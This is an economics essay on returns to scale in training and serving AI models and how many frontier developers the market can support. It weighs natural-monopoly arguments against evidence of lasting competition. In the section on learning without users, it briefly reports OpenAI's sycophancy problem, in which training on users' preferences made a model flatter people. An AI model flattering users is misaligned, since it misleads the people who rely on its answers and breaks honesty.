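# Returns to Scale in Training and Serving AI, and How Many Frontier Developers to Expect

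## How economists measure returns to scale

Returns to scale are the changes in cost, quality or income that come with size. Economists learned most of what they know about them from steel mills, breweries and power stations, but the subject now matters for companies that build artificial intelligence. A frontier developer, an organisation that trains models at or close to the highest capability available at the time, may spend tens of billions of dollars a year. One firm could end up with the whole market if growing larger keeps giving it lower costs and better models than its rivals, but there is room for a few firms, perhaps many, if that advantage fades beyond some size. Both views have defenders, who often mean different things by "scale".

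### What an AI developer pays for

Training covers the research, experiments, discarded runs and final run that produce a model. Nearly all of this work uses compute, which means computing work or the chips that do it. A developer pays for training once per model, however many people use it. Serving, also called inference, is running the finished model to answer users' requests, and its cost grows with use. Developers measure use in tokens, which are units of text about as long as a short word or part of one, and usually quote prices per million tokens.

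The one-off cost of training and the ongoing cost of serving are hard to separate cleanly. New models make old ones obsolete, so a developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep training, which makes training more like a yearly cost. The same chips can train one week and serve the next, so how to divide their cost is an accounting choice. Research spending is also largely sunk, meaning a firm cannot recover it on leaving the market, whereas chips have some resale value.

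### Three ratios under one name

In AI, "returns to scale" can refer to the capability gained per unit of training compute, the average cost of each token served, or the revenue earned per dollar spent. Researchers describe the first with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size and the data and compute used to train it. The other two also depend on customers, and can move in the opposite direction from the first.

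Suppose a developer raises its yearly training bill from $1 billion to $10 billion, and its model's score on a test rises from 60 to 70. The previous ten points took only an increase from $100 million to $1 billion, so the capability gained per training dollar has diminished. Suppose also that the better model attracts twenty times the use, raising the tokens served each year from 5 quadrillion to 100 quadrillion. If serving costs $2 per million tokens and the training bill is spread over all tokens served, the full cost per million falls from $2.20 to $2.10, so average cost improves even though capability returns have worsened.

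Revenue per dollar spent also depends on price. At a steady $3 per million tokens, it rises from $1.36 to $1.43. If a rival releases an equally good model and the price drops to $2.10, it falls to $1.00, leaving the developer with no profit. Evidence of diminishing returns to larger training runs therefore does not show whether large firms have a cost advantage, and even firms with a cost advantage may not make money.

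### From a cost curve to a number of firms

A firm has economies of scale when its average cost falls as it produces more. In the encyclopedia entry *Economies of Scale*, Joe Bain separates real economies, where a larger firm uses fewer resources per unit, from "strictly pecuniary" ones, where it only pays less for the same resources. A discount on chips for a very large buyer would be pecuniary. It saves society no resources, though it may hurt a smaller rival as much as a real economy of scale would.

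Economies of scope are the savings from making different products in one firm. They exist when C(x, y) is less than C(x, 0) + C(0, y), where C is total cost and x and y are the quantities of the two products. For example, a developer can use one trained model for both a chatbot and a coding tool. Lecraw (1978), in *Economies of Scale in Canadian Manufacturing*, warns that a firm with several products has no single cost curve, because its average cost depends on its mix of products and on how the production processes interact.

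A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more firms could. If C(q) is the cost of producing q units, this means that C(Q) is less than C(q₁) + C(q₂) for every way of splitting the total output Q into q₁ and q₂. Economists call such a cost function subadditive. The simplest model of an AI developer has this property at any level of output. In that model, C(q) = F + cq, where F is the fixed yearly cost of research and training and c is the constant cost of serving one unit. One firm can supply the market for F + cQ, while two firms need 2F + cQ because each has to train its own model.

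Average cost in this model is c + F/q, which keeps falling as q grows. In the factories Bain had in mind, average cost falls until the large specialised machines are fully busy. After that the firm can only build duplicates, so the curve goes flat. Bain called the start of the flat stretch the minimum optimal scale. An AI developer's curve has no flat stretch, because the developer can double its customers without training the same model again.

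Hence minimum efficient scale, the smallest output at which average cost is at or near its lowest, needs a stated margin. Call the margin e and ask at what output average cost comes within e of its floor c:

c + F/q = (1 + e)c, which gives q* = F/(ec).

If F is $10 billion a year, c is $2 per million tokens and e is 10 per cent, then q* is $10 billion divided by $0.20 per million tokens, or 50 quadrillion tokens a year. Average cost at that output is $2.20 per million tokens, so a firm that just covers its costs has sales of $110 billion a year, and a market of $330 billion a year has room for three such firms.

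| Margin e | q* (billion million tokens a year) | Average cost per million | Sales at average cost | Firms in a $330bn market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | $2.10 | $210bn | 1.6 |
| 10% | 50 | $2.20 | $110bn | 3 |
| 20% | 25 | $2.40 | $60bn | 5.5 |

The sales figure equals F(1 + e)/e, which does not depend on c. At a 10 per cent margin, an efficient firm needs sales of eleven times its fixed cost, however cheap serving becomes. Cheaper tokens make room for more developers only if customers spend more in total. Doubling F while the market stays the same size halves the number of firms it can support. The formula takes F as given, though in some models of entry firms choose it.

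The example is a natural monopoly by the strict definition, but having three firms wastes little. One firm could supply all 150 quadrillion tokens for $310 billion, while three would spend $330 billion. The difference is the cost of two extra training runs, about 6 per cent of the total, and customers might well pay less with three firms if competition prevented the $3 per million tokens that a monopolist could charge. Baumol and Fischer (1978), in *Cost-Minimizing Number of Firms and Determination of Industry Structure*, analyse the general problem for firms with several products, and note that the lowest point of a cost curve can be at an output far larger than customers would buy. The cheapest number of firms is then a poor guide unless we also know how much more the next-cheapest number would cost.

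No theory determines the value of e, but cattle feedlots show why people who measure costs still use some margin. *Economies of Size in Farming*, a 1967 survey by J. Patrick Madden for the USDA Economic Research Service, found that lots with room for 1,500 to 5,000 head could achieve nearly all the savings from size. Costs kept falling in larger lots, but by only $1 or $2 per animal, and a slightly better price for feed mattered more. Without a margin, almost every feedlot in the country would have been classed as too small.

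Comparing such an estimate with a real market requires a measure of concentration, such as the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared market shares in per cent. One firm with the whole market scores 10,000, three equal firms score 3,333, and many small firms score close to zero. Shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent give 4,600. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score. Here that is about 2.2, which describes the market better than a count of three firms does. If a market is much more concentrated than q* requires, something other than production costs is probably keeping it concentrated.

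### Engineering estimates

The most direct way to find an efficient size is to work out which inputs each step of production needs at different sizes and add up their costs. An easier variant is to ask managers and engineers who have already made these calculations. Bain used questionnaires and interviews to study 20 American manufacturing industries as they stood in the early 1950s. In two of them, a single plant of minimum optimal scale would have supplied 15 to 25 per cent of its national or regional market. In five others, it would have supplied less than 2.5 per cent.

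Bain also asked how much higher costs are at smaller plants, which matters as much as the location of the minimum. Plants a half to a quarter of the optimal size had significantly higher costs in only about 40 per cent of the industries. (In the AI example, a developer at half of q* has an average cost of $2.40, about 9 per cent above a firm at q*.) Running several plants saved nothing in half of the 12 industries with usable data, and 2 to 4 per cent in the rest. Yet Bain often found dominant firms that were from four or five to twenty or more times as large as they needed to be for efficiency. Pollock (2005), in *Efficient Size and Firm Concentration*, reports a similar, tentative conclusion from Scherer and Ross (1990) that concentration in American manufacturing was considerably higher than economies of scale required.

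An engineering estimate covers only the costs the engineer thought to include. Scherer and colleagues calculated in 1975 that Canada's domestic market had room for 2.9 breweries and 6.6 cement plants of efficient size. As Lecraw recounts, the four largest brewers were running 36 breweries, and the four largest cement firms 16 plants. The estimates had left out the cost of shipping beer and cement across Canada. Including it made the small plants look much more sensible. Smith (1955), in *Survey of the Empirical Evidence on Economies of Scale*, also notes that the method describes ideal plants, favours processes that engineers have already studied, and works much better for a plant than for a whole firm.

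In AI, this method suits serving better than research. Estimating the cost of serving requires the price and working life of the chips, their power consumption, the tokens each can produce at different loads, and the share of the day they stand idle. Research costs are harder to estimate. The cost of a final training run can be calculated, but the number of experiments and failed runs behind a good model is not a physical constant, and a talented team may need far fewer. The Committee on Price Determination's *Costs and the Size of Plants and Firms* (1943) cites Frank Knight's remark that the link between a firm's size and its efficiency is "largely a matter of personality and historical accident", which limits how precisely anyone can estimate F for a research laboratory.

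### Statistical cost functions

Economists can also use data on total cost, output and input prices from many firms. They fit an equation to the data to estimate the elasticity of cost, the percentage by which total cost rises when output rises by 1 per cent. An elasticity below 1 means economies of scale. With an elasticity of 0.8, a firm that doubles its output raises its total cost by about 74 per cent and lowers its average cost by 13 per cent. In the simple AI model, the elasticity at q* is 1/(1 + e), or 0.91 for a margin of 10 per cent.

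Electricity is the standard case. Nerlove (1963) used data on 145 American firms in 44 states in 1955. In *Reminiscences of “Returns to Scale in Electricity Supply”* (2022), Nerlove recalls modifying a textbook production function so that returns to scale could vary. The 1963 study was one of a long series that found economies of scale at every size observed. Christensen and Greene (1976), in *Economies of Scale in U.S. Electric Power Generation*, then used a more flexible equation to compare 1955 with 1970. In 1955 nearly all firms could still have lowered their average costs by growing. By 1970 firms on an essentially flat part of the average cost curve generated most of the country's power, and Christensen and Greene concluded that efficient production did not require a small number of extremely large firms. Bernstein and Parmeter's 2019 replication found that returns to scale continued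 to decline up to 1996. An industry that looks like a natural monopoly can therefore have room for competition fifteen years later.

Huettner and Landon (1978), in *Electric Utilities*, soon objected that the 1976 study covered only generation, although about half of a utility's costs lay elsewhere. They also rejected yearly output as the measure of scale. Because electricity is expensive to store, a utility must build enough capacity for its busiest hour, so two utilities with the same output can have very different costs if one has spikier demand. In their data on 74 utilities in 1971, production cost per unit fell with size and then rose. AI serving has a similar difficulty, since a developer can hardly stockpile answers at night for the next afternoon.

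Milton Friedman went further in a comment printed with Smith's survey. If a firm builds far too large a plant, its owners take the loss when they sell it at a lower price, and the new owner's books show an ordinary cost. The accounts then reflect how well investors revalue assets and show little about how size affects cost. Friedman also described what he called the regression fallacy. If two firms have identical outlays, but one sells 200 units in a good year and the other sells 100 in a bad year, the busier firm appears to have half the average cost, and the investigator reports economies of scale that do not exist. The same error would arise with an AI developer whose chatbot suddenly became popular.

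This is the least usable of the available methods for AI. The Christensen and Greene data, which Hayashi (2000) distributes for teaching in *Christensen-Greene76*, consist of 99 firm-level observations on eight variables. There are far fewer than 99 frontier developers, and adding earlier years would mix technologies that have little in common. An investigator would also need to divide costs between training and serving in the same way at every firm, but Smith found such divisions arbitrary even in manufacturing. The investigator would have to adjust output for quality too, because a million tokens from a weak model and a million from a strong one are different products.

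### The survivor technique

Stigler (1958), in *The Economies of Scale*, proposed a method that doesn't use cost data. He sorted the firms in an industry into size classes and compared each class's share of output at two dates. He took the classes that had kept or increased their share to be the efficient sizes, on the assumption that competition weeds out the others. For American steel, he found that a firm with about 2 per cent of national output was already large enough to be efficient, and Bain's separate work gave much the same figure. The method's advantage is that survival reflects everything a firm has to cope with, including the shipping costs and management troubles that engineers leave out. Friedman, who was scornful of cost accounts, thought changes in the distribution of firm sizes were a more promising source, provided the best size had not changed between the two dates.

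The agreement over steel was somewhat lucky. Lecraw describes a comparison by Paul Gorecki of survivor and engineering estimates for Canadian plants, in which the two differed widely in every industry. The closest match was shoes, at 1 against 1.7. Tariffs were one likely reason, since they protected plants that open competition would have closed. *Optimum Plant Size in United Kingdom Industries* (1973) makes the main criticism of the technique, which is that success in a market often depends on things other than efficiency. A firm with a patent or a protected home market can survive even if it is inefficient. The technique also doesn't show how much higher costs are for firms of the wrong size. Giordano (2003), in *Using the Survivor Technique to Estimate Returns to Scale*, still defends it as workable for industries that meet its conditions.

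The technique needs data that are comparatively easy to get for AI: each developer's share of revenue or of tokens served, at two dates, with the developers grouped by size. But it is doubtful that AI meets the technique's conditions. With so few firms, a size class may contain a single company, whose success may depend on one good model. Investors, or a parent company with profits from another business, can also keep a developer growing for years while it sells below cost, so its survival over that period is evidence about its backers' patience. The technique would become informative once developers had to pay for both training and serving out of customer revenue.

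## The view that one firm will come to dominate

In the simple cost model, one developer can always supply the market more cheaply than two. The case for a single dominant firm combines this with reasons to expect the leader's advantage to grow. The economist Anton Korinek and the technology-policy researcher Jai Vipra have made this case at the greatest length, in successive versions of a paper that the journal Economic Policy published in 2025. Two law professors, Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, make a related case that focuses more on chips and cloud computing. None of the four flatly predicts that one firm will win.

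### Costly to train, cheap to run, useful for everything

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, list the fixed costs of a foundation model (a large model that developers can adapt to many uses) as computing power, data, talent and overheads such as energy. Each answer costs little by comparison, so an entrant must operate on a large scale to match an incumbent's average cost. In a footnote, they accept that a single producer would be efficient but would also have substantial market power.

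The NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications and information policy, compares AI models with books and television shows, which are also expensive to make and cheap to copy. But there are thousands of publishers, so this cost structure alone can't be enough to produce a monopoly. AI differs in how fast its fixed cost has grown. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that the compute used to train leading models grew about 4.1-fold a year over 15 years, and spending on it about 3.1-fold. If the market grows more slowly than this spending, it can support fewer developers each year.

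The level of the cost is less certain than its growth. An early 2024 draft of Korinek and Vipra's *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2024) put the cost of Google's Gemini at about $630 million, three quarters of it for compute. By November, they put the compute cost of Gemini Ultra, the largest version, at $130 million. Both figures came from the research group Epoch. The argument from growth still holds after a correction of that size, but an estimate of efficient firm size based on the first figure would have been more than three times too high.

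The next premise is economies of scope. One model can copyedit, plan a holiday, find errors in code and give health advice, and fine-tuning it for a task (further training on a smaller, specialised dataset) costs far less than training a new one. Vipra and Korinek suggest that, in the extreme case, developers may be competing for the entire economy. Economies of scope support the case for one firm less than they seem to. They explain why a general model beats a collection of specialised ones, but every rival with a general model has the same advantage. Each new use also brings in revenue to cover the cost of training, so the market can support more developers. And the data needed for fine-tuning often belong to the customer, such as a hospital with its own treatment records.

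### Data, chips and people

In a data feedback loop, more users supply more training data, which improve the model and attract more users. Vipra and Korinek thought in 2023 that such effects existed but were minor compared with the savings from scale. A year later they added that user data were not the main source of gains in quality. They also cited the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that a data loop can favour the lagging firm if the value of extra data falls quickly enough. The leader then gains less from another million conversations than the follower does. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, give data more weight and think network effects may be significant for some kinds of model. Separately, user inertia may keep people with a familiar chatbot whether or not their conversations improve it.

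The evidence that inputs are scarce is strongest for chips. Narechania and Sitaraman report that Nvidia had between 80 and 95 per cent of the market for AI graphics processors, that only Samsung could manufacture chips as small and powerful as those of the Taiwanese firm TSMC, and that a single Dutch company, ASML, sold the machines needed to make them. In cloud computing, Amazon had over 30 per cent of the market and Microsoft close to 20. Some businesses have said that even a 20 per cent discount would not make them switch cloud provider.

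These facts concern suppliers, and they could lead to a dominant AI developer only if one developer could obtain chips its rivals couldn't. Nvidia sold to all the leading developers, and Vipra and Korinek note that it gave preferential access to CoreWeave, a newer cloud company, to make the cloud market more competitive. Exclusive contracts are a better reason for concern. Microsoft's investment made it OpenAI's only cloud provider, and Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft could use this position to stifle OpenAI once it had competing models of its own. Microsoft's power as a supplier could therefore leave one fewer independent developer, but it gives OpenAI no way to become dominant.

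Skilled staff are also scarce, which may favour leaders more directly. Researchers want plenty of compute and good colleagues to learn from, so an entrant has to pay a premium to hire them away. New experts take years to train. Vipra and Korinek add that talent and compute are much easier to find for models somewhat behind the frontier, where they expected intense competition.

### Models that speed up the next model

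In 2023 Vipra and Korinek mentioned self-improving models only as something that could change the outlook later. By November 2024 they treated self-improvement as a separate force, which they called an intelligence feedback loop. A lab with better models in-house can write and test code faster, so it finishes its next model sooner and pulls further ahead. In the extreme case, which the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, a model improves itself without human help and its owner leaves everyone else behind.

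Korinek and Vipra add the condition that further progress must not become harder too quickly. Their argument also assumes that the leader keeps its best model to itself for a while, because otherwise rivals can buy the same help. Their evidence was Google's 2024 announcement that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. That shows AI was being used in research and development, but it doesn't show whether a lead widens, since Google's rivals were also using AI to write code.

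The research loop has become the most important premise in the argument for a single winner. Fixed costs limit how many firms a market can hold, but they don't determine which firm survives or prevent a second from matching it, whereas a research loop could do both.

### How much each author claims

*Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (Narechania, 2022), the earliest and most cautious of these works, concludes that some applications of machine learning may be natural monopolies, particularly where development and computing costs are especially high and network effects especially strong. Narechania and Sitaraman say that an oligopoly already controls the technologies beneath AI applications, but they say only that the number of models that can exist for a given type of application "may be quite limited". Notes to an interview with Narechania, *Regulating AI as a Natural Monopoly*, use the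 phrase "natural monopoly or natural oligopoly", which allows for either one dominant firm or a few.

Vipra and Korinek made the strongest claim in 2023, when they saw a "strong tendency" towards natural monopoly, but in the same paper they allowed for a small number of leading producers. Three firms at the frontier would be consistent with nearly everything these authors have written.

*Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, a RAND Corporation report by Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk (2024), takes a more systematic approach. It sets out five conditions that bear on natural monopoly in any industry: a homogeneous product, economies of scale, sunk costs, network effects and economies of scope. It then describes how developers produce foundation models, adapts the conditions to that process and applies them to the existing market.

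Natural monopoly is about the cost of supplying the same good, a condition that gets little attention in the other works but matters a good deal. If customers want one model for programming and another for conversation, a second training run adds variety and doesn't simply duplicate the first. Sunk costs matter for a different reason, because an entrant has to risk an outlay that the incumbent has already made. The RAND paper also classes the compute for serving as a variable cost, and as less significant than the fixed costs. That ranking matters a lot, and it doesn't hold in the worked example with three developers and a market of $330 billion, where serving made up most of the cost and the two extra training runs added only 6 per cent.

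### From one leader to sixteen labs

When Vipra and Korinek wrote in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. By their next draft, for a meeting in April 2024, Google's Gemini Ultra had nearly matched it. GPT-4 scored 90.1 and Gemini Ultra 90.0 on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The next model, from the French company Mistral, scored 81.2, and Anthropic's Claude 2 was sixth with 78.5. In March, before the meeting, a newer Anthropic model briefly topped a popular leaderboard.

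That draft also reported that, at the end of 2023, OpenAI had 39 per cent of spending on generative AI, Microsoft 30 per cent and Google 7 per cent. Microsoft was selling OpenAI's models, so it is reasonable to count the two as one source. The Herfindahl index is then at least 4,810, equivalent to at most about two equal firms. Counting them separately gives a minimum of 2,470, equivalent to at most about four. In their abstract, Korinek and Vipra now wrote of a tendency towards concentration instead of natural monopoly, though *AI monopolies*, the summary in Economic Policy, still warned that the market might become "extremely concentrated".

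By November 2024, 16 labs had models rated above the original GPT-4 on the LMSYS leaderboard. People on the site compare two models' answers to the same request, and the results are used to give each model a rating like a chess player's. OpenAI's best model had 1,340 points and Anthropic's, in fourth place, had 1,286. That 54-point gap means users would prefer OpenAI's answer about 58 per cent of the time. OpenAI had cut the price of a given amount of output by 92 per cent in under 20 months.

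The 16 labs had passed a model that was 20 months old and now rated 1,186. By the same formula, OpenAI's newest model would beat it about 71 per cent of the time. The count is therefore good evidence that other labs can reach an old frontier, but weaker evidence of how many can stay at the current one. Korinek and Vipra's table of leaders listed four names, with Meta and several Chinese labs not far behind.

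Korinek and Vipra still expected pressure towards concentration because of the history of digital platforms, where a first mover attracted many rivals, everyone lost money for years, and one or a few survivors went on to earn monopoly profits. Observers thought AI prices in 2024 barely covered the cost of serving. Economists call this Bertrand competition, in which firms with near-identical products undercut each other until price equals unit cost and nothing is left to pay for training. Some smaller developers were already giving up. Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI alongside a $650 million licensing deal, Amazon made a similar arrangement with Adept, and Google made one with Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of staying in the race was a major reason these developers gave up.

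This is plausible, but it makes the view hard to test. A market with one leader would fit the view, but so would a market with many competitors, since the shake-out might still be coming. Unless proponents say roughly when to expect the shake-out, no amount of competition could count against their view.

### When the market grows as well

Korinek and Vipra also note that the market grows as models improve, and they say it is unclear whether investment requirements or expected profits will rise faster. If profits rise faster, the argument from fixed costs could fail.

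The number of efficient developers a market can support depends on the ratio of total sales to one developer's fixed cost. If the fixed cost triples every year while sales double, a market with room for six developers has room for four after one year and fewer than two after three years. If sales also triple every year, the market still has room for six.

Korinek and Vipra put the market for generative AI at $3 billion in 2023, and cite forecasts that the technology may underpin 7 to 10 per cent of world output within a decade, or $7 trillion to $10 trillion in a $100 trillion economy. Even on the generous assumption that all of that would be revenue for developers, sales would grow about 2.2-fold a year, compared with 3.1-fold for training costs. That gap would strongly favour concentration if it lasted, but ten years of 3.1-fold growth would turn the $130 million spent on Gemini Ultra's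 compute into roughly $11 trillion for a single model, which is more than the whole market and more than any firm would pay. Korinek and Vipra accept that the growth in training costs must eventually slow, and once it does, the past trend is a poor guide to how many developers the market can support.

### What would refute it

Parts of the case follow logically from their assumptions. If training has a fixed cost and the cost of serving each query is constant, one firm can supply the market most cheaply. If fixed costs grow faster than sales, fewer firms can operate efficiently. If a better model speeds up research by more than rising difficulty slows it down, and rivals can't use that model, its developer's lead grows. Evidence is needed to tell whether these conditions hold, and whether the claims about data, inputs and the shake-out are true.

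| Empirical premise | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Training costs grow faster than the market | Customer revenue keeps pace with training budgets for several years |
| Serving is a minor cost beside training | Serving takes most of developers' spending, so duplicate training adds little |
| Leading models are interchangeable | Customers regularly pay for several models and use them for different work |
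| More users make a better model | Developers with few users match the quality of those with many |
| Leaders can lock up chips and talent | New firms obtain enough of both to reach the frontier |
| Better in-house models widen a lead | The gap between leader and followers stays level or shrinks as AI does more of the research |
| Losses will force a shake-out | Several developers pay for training and serving from customer revenue at the same time |

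xAI's entry was one test of the premise about chips and talent. Elon Musk founded the company in March 2023, and its Grok-2 model ranked among the top three within 17 months. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign of how open the market is to anyone willing to spend enough. xAI's rise counts against the idea that early leaders had closed the market to newcomers, but few entrants have a founder with Musk's access to money.

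## The view that competition will last

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, expect AI developers to keep competing. Their paper, *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), replies mainly to Narechania and Sitaraman, who they think make the clearest call for regulation now. Goldstein and Salib point out that the main works predicting monopoly came before two important changes. Developers now improve models largely by having them practise on problems, and companies such as China's DeepSeek release cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

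Goldstein and Salib make four claims about general-purpose models: the market is already competitive, the cost of entering it is falling fast, fixed costs are small compared with demand, and user data matter little to progress. They set aside chips and cloud computing, which they agree look more concentrated. A developer could therefore have many rivals, as they predict, and still depend on a single supplier of chips or cloud computing.

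Their evidence for the first claim is that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all had a plausible claim to the best model within two or three years. Prices fell too. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for its o3 model and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5, released in August 2025. Goldstein and Salib also note that Google looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017, when it had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had plenty of money and computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it. This is good evidence that a technical lead doesn't keep competitors out. But those firms entered when a frontier model cost far less to train, so their success is weaker evidence about entry today.

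### If railway track kept getting cheaper

Goldstein and Salib explain why entry costs fall by imagining a nineteenth century in which the cost of laying railway track halved every eight months. A few years after the first company built its line, a rival could build another for much less and compete on price. The second line would duplicate the first, but the money wasted on duplication would also halve every eight months. After four years, a line that had cost $64 million would cost $1 million to duplicate, and even slightly better service would justify building the second line.

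The eight-month figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how quickly better methods had reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months, which means a yearly reduction in the compute needed of between 45 and 81 per cent.

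Goldstein and Salib's other reason is that capability grows slowly with compute. Suppose a model's error is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.05. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would then have an error only 12 per cent higher. Followers can therefore stay close while spending much less than the leader, which would have to spend enormously to pull ahead.

The railway comparison falls short because the halving applies to a fixed level of performance, while the frontier keeps moving. Goldstein and Salib themselves cite, in a footnote, an Epoch AI analysis which found that the compute cost of the largest training runs was doubling every eight months. At these rates, if a model cost $100 million, a rival could match it two years later for $12.5 million, but a training run at the new frontier would cost $800 million, or 64 times as much. The comparison explains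 why many firms can sell something like last year's best model, but it doesn't show that many can afford to build this year's.

Better methods may also save small entrants less compute than the average suggests. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from small models and measured how much extra compute they then needed. The improvements that helped equally at every scale cut compute by less than a factor of ten in total. Most of the gain they could reconstruct came from two changes that save more as compute grows: the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than its predecessor to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. The largest models in these experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable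 numbers inside a model), so applying the results to frontier models requires a long extrapolation. If the pattern holds at that scale, rich developers have gained more from better methods than poor ones have.

### One billion dollars against ten

Goldstein and Salib support the third claim, that fixed costs are small relative to demand, with rough figures for OpenAI. Training GPT-5 may have cost $1 billion up front. The marginal cost of serving ChatGPT's more than 900 million users is perhaps $5 billion, and OpenAI expected over $13 billion of revenue in 2025. They conclude that fixed costs don't shut newcomers out of a market where revenue exceeds these costs by so much.

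They are right on these numbers. With a 10 per cent margin, an efficient firm needs sales of eleven times its fixed cost, or $11 billion here, and OpenAI's sales had already passed that.

The $5 billion for serving is probably too low, but correcting it does little to weaken the argument. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 serving bill at about $8.8 billion and its revenue at $13.1 billion, which still leaves enough for a $1 billion training run. The training figure is a bigger problem because it leaves out earlier experiments and failed runs. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development that year, more than its revenue. With a fixed cost of $15 billion, the efficient firm needs sales of $165 billion, nearly 13 times what OpenAI had.

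Goldstein and Salib anticipate part of this objection in their footnotes. They reply that nobody has to repeat research once it has been done, so anyone can now train a model as good as DeepSeek's V3 for about $5 million. They attribute the leading developers' losses mostly to heavy investment in research and growth, and doubt that earlier models lost money.

The first reply applies more to followers than to a firm trying to stay at the frontier, and even followers seem to need a lot of research. If they could skip the exploration, final training runs should take up a larger share of their research computing budget than of a frontier firm's. Denain and Wu (2026) found in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the share was about 10 per cent at OpenAI, 12 per cent at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 23 per cent at another, MiniMax. MiniMax's share fits the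 prediction, but Z.ai's is only slightly higher than OpenAI's. This is weak evidence either way, because it covers only three companies and the error margins are wide.

### Learning without users

The fourth claim concerns the data feedback loop. Until late 2024, developers improved models mainly by training them on more and more human-written text. Goldstein and Salib argue that reinforcement learning has since become the most important method. A model makes many attempts at a hard problem with a checkable answer, such as a math problem, and training strengthens whatever produced the correct attempts. Progress then depends on engineers who can devise good problems and build virtual environments for the model to work in, and having many users contributes little.

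They accept that conversations with users probably improve models somewhat, but expect the benefit to shrink and eventually turn into harm. Their example is OpenAI's trouble with sycophancy, where too much training on users' preferences made a model flatter people. They also think user data could matter again for physical work. A model learning to be an electrician might have to watch a person by video and direct their hands, although the developer might well be paying that person.

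This argument omits the fixed cost of reinforcement learning environments, which a developer must pay for however few customers it has. The move to reinforcement learning may therefore weaken one force towards monopoly while strengthening another.

### Whether nearly as good is good enough

Fast followers limit a leader's profits only if customers will accept a slightly older or weaker model. Goldstein and Salib say the leader can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that no open-weight model can do. Those tasks may be few but still account for most of the money.

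Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* describes a study of OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models, by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue. At release, open models performed about 90 per cent as well as closed ones (those that only their developers control), and they cost 23 cents per million tokens on average, against $1.86 for closed models. Yet between May and September 2025, closed models had almost 80 per cent of use and 96 per cent of revenue, even though OpenRouter's customers are more willing than most to try open models. Nagle attributes part of closed models' lead to the cost of switching, worries about security and mistaken beliefs about quality, so the figures don't measure only demand for the newest models.

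Use has shifted towards followers since then, but the spending that pays for frontier training has shifted much less. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), which covers a similar service, reports that open-weight models rose from 11 per cent of tokens in April 2026 to 29 per cent in June but still received under 4 per cent of spending. Among American businesses that pay for AI, the share buying from platforms that serve open models rose from 4.5 per cent in January to 6.1 per cent in July, according to figures from the payments company Ramp in Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026).

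### The industry's own study

In November 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, published a broader case for lasting competition, *Generative AI* (2026). The consultancy RBB Economics prepared the study for CCIA, using evidence up to October. RBB concluded that the evidence was consistent with effective competition and that governments should stay vigilant but avoid broad, pre-emptive regulation. Jones (2026), in *New CCIA Study Finds Generative AI Market Remains Dynamic and Competitive*, lists the main findings.

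| Measure | Finding |
|---|---|
| Price of GPT-3.5-level performance | Fell more than 280-fold in two years |
| Price of GPT-4-level performance | Fell 98%, from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens, by the end of 2025 |
| Top place on a coding leaderboard | Changed hands 13 times in 22 months |
| New models in 2025 | More than 90, from 28 firms |
| Companies using several model families | 78% use two or more, 59% three or more |
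| Three largest US developers' share of use on one gateway | Fell from 72% to 29% in the year to June 2026 |
| Start-ups' share of AI application revenue | Rose from 36% to 63% in 2025 |

Prices have fallen for a fixed level of quality, as in the railway comparison, but customers who keep moving to better models may save nothing. On Vercel's gateway, the average price per token rose almost 20 per cent in May 2026 and was flat in June. Some low prices may also be temporary. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) compares them with Amazon's early discounts, which ended once the company had to cover its costs.

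The 13 changes of leader show that no firm has secured the top place, but three firms taking turns could have produced them. The figure for start-ups concerns applications, many of which run on another company's model. The gateway figure measures use, and Vercel's data show how much use and spending can differ. The finding that most companies buy several model families is stronger evidence, because it counts directly against the idea that leading models are interchangeable and a company needs only one.

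The association's members have an interest in the conclusion. RBB had already reached similar conclusions about Europe in *Why current GenAI market dynamics suggest competition is working* (Curry, Haraj Touzani and colleagues, 2025), which the association supported, and about the Asia-Pacific region in another report. This is a reason to examine what RBB chose to count, but not to reject the figures, several of which come from other sources. *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026) also describes falling prices and contested leadership, but predicts that the structural risks to competition will intensify.

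*Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on consumers, using card payments by 174 million people in the United States. In April 2026, 2.9 per cent of them paid for at least one major AI service and 2.4 per cent paid OpenAI, so more than four fifths of paying customers paid OpenAI. But only 20 to 45 per cent of a provider's customers stayed for a year, and switching rose around major model releases. Egan and colleagues conclude that providers will have little power over prices unless one firm's models become much better than the rest.

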